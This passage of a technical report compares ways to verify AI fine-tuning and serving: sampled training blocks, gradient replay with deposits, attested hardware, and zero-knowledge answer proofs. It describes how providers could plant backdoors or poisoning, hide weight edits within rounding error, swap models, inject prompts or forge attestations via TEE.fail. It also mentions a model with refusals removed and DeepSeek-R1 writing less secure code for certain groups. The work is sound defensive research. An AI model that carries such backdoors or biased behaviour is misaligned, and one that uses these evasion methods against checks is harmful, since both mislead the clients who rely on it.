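| Edits 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

The poisoning figures apply to a provider that packs the bad examples into as few steps as possible. A client can still find them with fairly little checking, because training data can enter only through the first layers and the client can aim its checks there. The 97.8% figure requires more checking than it appears to, because the arithmetic works only if the 10% refers to all the blocks in the run, which is enough to cover about 85% of those that receive examples. Grouping the bad examples can also weaken the attack, as it did with Souly and colleagues' backdoor.

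An edit to the weights is harder to find because the client does not know where to look. Halving the number of layers per block raises the chance of detection in the last row from 50% to about 75%, but slows training.

Checking only 5% of the Llama run takes more than five minutes (about seven blocks at 48 seconds each), while the training itself took 76 seconds. The checks run on ordinary processors, which leaves expensive GPUs free, and several TEEs can share the work.

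The client should start checking blocks only after training has finished. If it checks them during training, the provider can watch when the TEE is busy, estimate how often the client checks, and alter later blocks accordingly. The provider can learn nothing this way once it has submitted every fingerprint.

### Honest rounding errors

Two machines can correctly run the same calculation and get slightly different results. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a machine keeps three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because it rounds 100.4 down twice. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 100.8, which it rounds up to 101. Different chips split long sums in different ways, so a check that required identical results would flag honest providers. The check has to allow small differences, and a dishonest provider can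 try to hide a change within them.

Jin and colleagues measured how much room this leaves for tampering. They compared *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format with between two and three significant digits, with *float32*, a 32-bit format with about seven. Bfloat16 was precise enough for checks on training, because the smallest weight changes that planted a backdoor or altered a chosen answer were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors.

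Bfloat16 was too imprecise for checking served answers. The researchers looked for the smallest changes to a model's activations that would alter its answer, and in many configurations these were about the same size as bfloat16's rounding errors or smaller. No threshold could separate the two without many false alarms. Float32 reduced the rounding errors by three to four orders of magnitude, to well below the smallest successful change, so the researchers recommend it as the minimum precision for verifying answers.

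They add that the attack would be hard to carry out, because the provider would have to work out a new change for every question while the user waited. But the remedy, float32, would cost providers more money because it needs twice the memory of bfloat16, and they commonly serve models with 16 bits per weight or fewer. AFTUNE's records slowed Qwen3-14B's answers by only 7–15% and took up about 1 to 3 MB per request. Since these experiments used bfloat16 by default, those figures probably don't include the added overhead of float32.

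For open-weight models, a client can use a lighter check. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes compact fingerprints of a model's activations that tolerate differences between machines but reveal a changed model, prompt or precision. Prime Intellect, where the researchers work, later found a copy of a model with its refusals removed behind one of its endpoints. Someone with the original weights could probably have detected that copy from such fingerprints, provided the intruder had not forged them. A check on activations must also cover how the software chose each token. Otherwise a provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model, run the text through the genuine model and submit the genuine model's activations.

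### Comparing gradients

OVIG, the system that Su and colleagues tested against skipped microbatches and three other shortcuts, replays longer stretches of training and does not need a TEE. The client first publishes the complete recipe for the job, including the base model, the data, the order of the examples, the random seeds and the numerical precision. Fixing the order matters because reordering the examples can by itself damage a model.

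The provider saves the weights at regular intervals and posts a fingerprint of the saved copies on a blockchain, a public record that it cannot rewrite. A random draw selects which intervals to check only after the provider posts the fingerprint. A committee of auditors reruns the training in each selected interval from the saved starting weights and gets weights that differ slightly from the provider's.

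The auditors then compute the gradient at both sets of weights, using the same batch of examples, and compare the two gradients number by number. They set limits at several percentiles of the differences. For example, half of the differences must be below one limit and 90% below a higher one. A single average could hide a large change to a few weights. Comparing the weights directly would be less sensitive, because training software often caps or shrinks updates before applying them.

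The researchers derived the limits from honest runs on ten types of GPU, then tripled them for safety. Even without this margin, the system rejected at most 0.433% of honest steps. With the margin, the highest rejection rate was 1.1% of honest intervals, when the researchers reused limits on a different dataset. At that rate, an audit of ten intervals would fail an honest provider about 10% of the time, so a client would benefit from setting the limits with data similar to its own.

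None of the attacks succeeded, including some by a simulated provider that knew the limits and tried to stay within them. Three earlier methods each failed in at least one setting. OVIG added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the runs needed to set the limits. Saving the weights every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduced the storage by a factor of 1,996. This would help the insurer little, because its whole job takes only 1,875 steps with 16 examples per batch and would fit in a single interval, so the auditors would have to repeat all of it.

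OVIG also uses money as a deterrent. The provider pays a deposit, and it loses both this and its fee if any check fails. Honesty pays better if

(p − f) × (R + D) > S + (1 − p) × V

where p is the chance of detecting the deviation, f the chance of failing an honest provider, R the fee, D the deposit, S the money the provider saves by cheating, and V anything else it gains if it gets away with it. Suppose the fee is $1,200, cheating saves $900, p is 65% and f is 0.5%. A deposit of about $200 is then enough. But if somebody offers $100,000 for a small backdoor that saves no computation and that the audit detects half the time, the deposit has to be almost $100,000. Even that would deter only the company, since an employee who takes a bribe does not pay the deposit.

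Privacy is the biggest obstacle for many clients, because the auditors need the training data and the weights, and Su and colleagues offer no way to keep the data private during a dispute. The method suits open models and data that the client can share, so the insurer could not use it on its claims records. It also assumes that most of the committee is honest, and it does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored records.

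### Serving inside attested hardware

A provider can also run the model itself inside protected hardware. When the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with the hardware's own key. The client compares the signed fingerprint with that of the software it agreed to. This process is called *remote attestation*.

In principle, one attestation check can cover almost every step between the question and the answer, if the agreed software contains the chat template, the tokenizer and the sampling code, and loads only weights with a particular fingerprint. The check does not cover faults that appear after the machine has started, such as a flipped bit in memory.

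*Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* outlines a system of this kind, which Anthropic designed with the security firm Pattern Labs. A small program called a loader runs in an isolated virtual machine. A separate server holds the keys that decrypt the model's weights and the users' questions, and releases them only after the loader's fingerprint passes a check. The loader accepts only code that several engineers have reviewed. The rest of the serving software can change freely because it never handles unencrypted data.

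The design protects secrets but does not by itself show a client which model answered. Anthropic's own key server determines whether a machine is trustworthy, though the company is exploring versions in which outside parties check the code and run their own key servers. Sharing encrypted memory with AI chips was not well established, so Anthropic planned to rely on its data-centre providers for physical security.

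Attested hardware is already in commercial use. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, an online review of such systems, Google checks the attestation of its machines against "internal reference values". That protects Google from an intruder who swaps the software on a server, but a client without those values has to trust Google's report of the result. Apple went further with its Private Cloud Compute servers, introduced in 2024. It publishes the fingerprints of their software in a public log, and a user's device will not send data to a server whose software is not listed. Most clients have much weaker evidence. noze describes ordinary logs as the level of proof available in production, and on Amazon Bedrock request logging is off by default.

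These systems are weakest against attackers with physical access to the hardware. noze notes that NVIDIA's description of its protected H100 chips excludes "sophisticated physical attacks". In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD servers. They placed a device between the processor and its memory, using less than $1,000 worth of ordinary equipment. The processor encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text. The team used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including some that sign attestations.

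With such a key, an attacker can sign a statement that the agreed software is running in a TEE while other software runs without any protection. The researchers showed that this also undermines the attestation of NVIDIA's protected GPUs. The attack requires attaching a device to the server, which a remote intruder cannot do, but the provider and some of its employees can, and they can take as long as they like. Attestation is therefore strong evidence that a remote intruder has not changed the software, but weaker evidence that a determined provider has not. AFTUNE has the same weakness, because its checks run in Intel TEEs and its security analysis excludes attacks on them.

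### Zero-knowledge proofs of an answer

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a client check that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its secret inputs, which here are the model's weights. It does not depend on trusted hardware.

Checking a calculation can take far less work than doing it. Suppose someone multiplies two large tables of numbers, A and B, and claims that the result is C. A checker can pick a random list of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. For instance, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). With r = (1, 2), both sides equal (63, 143). If the last entry of C were 51, C × r would be (63, 145), and the two sides would no longer match. For tables with thousands of rows, this check saves nearly all the work, and a wrong C is very unlikely to pass. Modern proof systems use similar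 random checks and add a way to hide the secret numbers.

Proofs have been hard to use because making them takes so much computation. Jin and colleagues chose TEEs because the best proof systems they knew of needed thousands of times as much computation as running the model. One took up to 15 minutes for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights.

A system called FlashProve has since greatly reduced this overhead. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as joint work with researchers at the universities EPFL and MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, among others. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) describes two stages. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes and is good for some 16 million requests. Then, for each request, a GPU produces a proof that the committed model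 generated the tokens in the answer.

The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion weights that uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. The work of proving depends on the smaller number, which is one reason for the speed. These figures come from Razzaq and from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*:

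| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed on one H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
| GPU time compared with running the model normally | About 72 to 94 times as much |
| Size of one proof (1,024 tokens) | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check one proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| One-off download for the client | 6.5 MB |

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one system had produced a proof for Maverick before FlashProve, and it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. FlashProve needs about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens when it handles 24 requests together, but each answer must wait for its whole batch, which takes nearly four minutes. Proving one request alone takes about a minute.

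Proving every answer would be too expensive, since it would multiply the GPU bill by more than 70, but a client could ask for proofs of a random sample. It would have to choose the sample after receiving the answers, so that the provider could not treat those requests differently. The provider cannot produce a valid proof for a request it diverted to another model, so any diverted request in the sample would expose the substitution. By the formula used for black-box tests, 300 proofs give a 95% chance of catching a provider that diverts 1% of requests. One H100 could generate them in about 46 minutes, and the client would download 5.6 GB. The statistical audits of endpoints need more queries to detect a diversion this small, and they can also raise false alarms.

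FlashProve is still a prototype, and Anthropic calls it "intermediate progress". It handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, which a long system prompt alone could use up. The tests used a version of the model with 4-bit weights. Proof systems also generally need a calculation to give exactly the same result every time, without even rounding differences, so a provider would have to make its serving software match the calculation in the proof.

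Some of the evidence that FlashProve is secure comes from Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The team used it to prove FlashProve's main security properties and to build a slow reference version of FlashProve's checking program. A faster version matched the reference version on every test. Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean description and the working code match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand.

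*AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a research meeting, describes proof of which model version is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Such proof would let an outside evaluator confirm that customers are getting the model it tested. It could also help a developer detect tampering by its own staff.

### Proofs of fine-tuning

Proving that training was done correctly is harder. FlashProve uses one 39-minute commitment for millions of answers because the weights stay the same, but training changes them at every step. If the insurer trained all the weights of a model that large, and the provider needed a new commitment after each of the 1,875 steps, the commitments alone would take about 51 days.

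LoRA avoids most of this problem because it trains only a small set of additional weights. VeriLoRA, a 2025 system, produces zero-knowledge proofs for LoRA training. Jin and colleagues say that the proofs require too much computation for the system to be used beyond LoRA. For now, a client that wants evidence about full fine-tuning has to rely on replaying samples.

### Which deviations each approach can detect

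The table compares the approaches against the five classes of deviation. It assumes that the hardware is intact and that the client actually carries out the checks:

| Approach | Under-training | Substituted base model | Poisoning and backdoors | Serving the wrong model | Fabricated or altered responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markers (vTune) | Only if the provider skips training entirely | No | No | Only the untuned model | No |
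| Sampled blocks (AFTUNE) | Yes, with few checks | Yes | Added data: yes, with checks on the inputs. Small edits to weights: by chance | Yes, with float32 | Yes, up to the model's output |
| Sampled intervals (OVIG) | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the intervals checked | No | No |
| Attested hardware | Only if training runs inside it | Only if training runs inside it | Only if training runs inside it | Yes | Yes, within the attested software |
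| Proof of an answer (FlashProve) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the client compares the answer with the proof |
| Proof of training (VeriLoRA) | In principle, for LoRA | In principle, for LoRA | In principle, for LoRA | No | No |

A client that wants to verify both training and serving needs evidence that the model answering its requests is the one whose training was checked. FlashProve can show that the same fine-tuned weights produced every answer, but the provider may have cut short the training run that produced those weights. AFTUNE links the two stages by starting its checks on answers from the fingerprint of the finished, checked model.

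### What a valid proof leaves open

A commitment binds the provider to a set of weights, whatever they contain. If the base model already had a backdoor when the provider committed to it, every later check will pass. The checks would also miss DeepSeek-R1's tendency to write less secure code for certain groups, which was present in the weights that DeepSeek released. Jin and colleagues require the provider to commit before it has a contract with the client. This prevents the provider from preparing a base model to attack that client in particular, but it doesn't protect against a flaw that affects everyone.

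A proof also ties an answer to a particular input, which may include text the client did not write. One reseller in Dragos' investigation added 1,000 tokens of its own instructions to every question. A proof would still be valid in such a case, because the genuine model would have processed the longer text correctly. The client can notice the addition only if it sees the complete input in the proof, or has a commitment to the system prompt and chat template as well as the weights.

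A router can also replace a phone number or a link after the model has finished, and the proof for the original answer will still be valid. To detect this, the client has to convert the tokens in the proof into text and compare the result with the text it received. It should use its own copy of the vocabulary file for the conversion, because a tampered entry in the provider's copy could change a link without invalidating the proof or causing a mismatch.

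Checks also take time, but people and programs act on answers at once. An AFTUNE check of one language-model answer takes 6 to 27 seconds, and a batch of FlashProve proofs takes nearly four minutes. The insurer could delay a large payment for that long, but it could hardly keep a customer waiting in a chat. A coding agent that runs each command as it arrives may install the wrong package before the client learns that the proof does not match.
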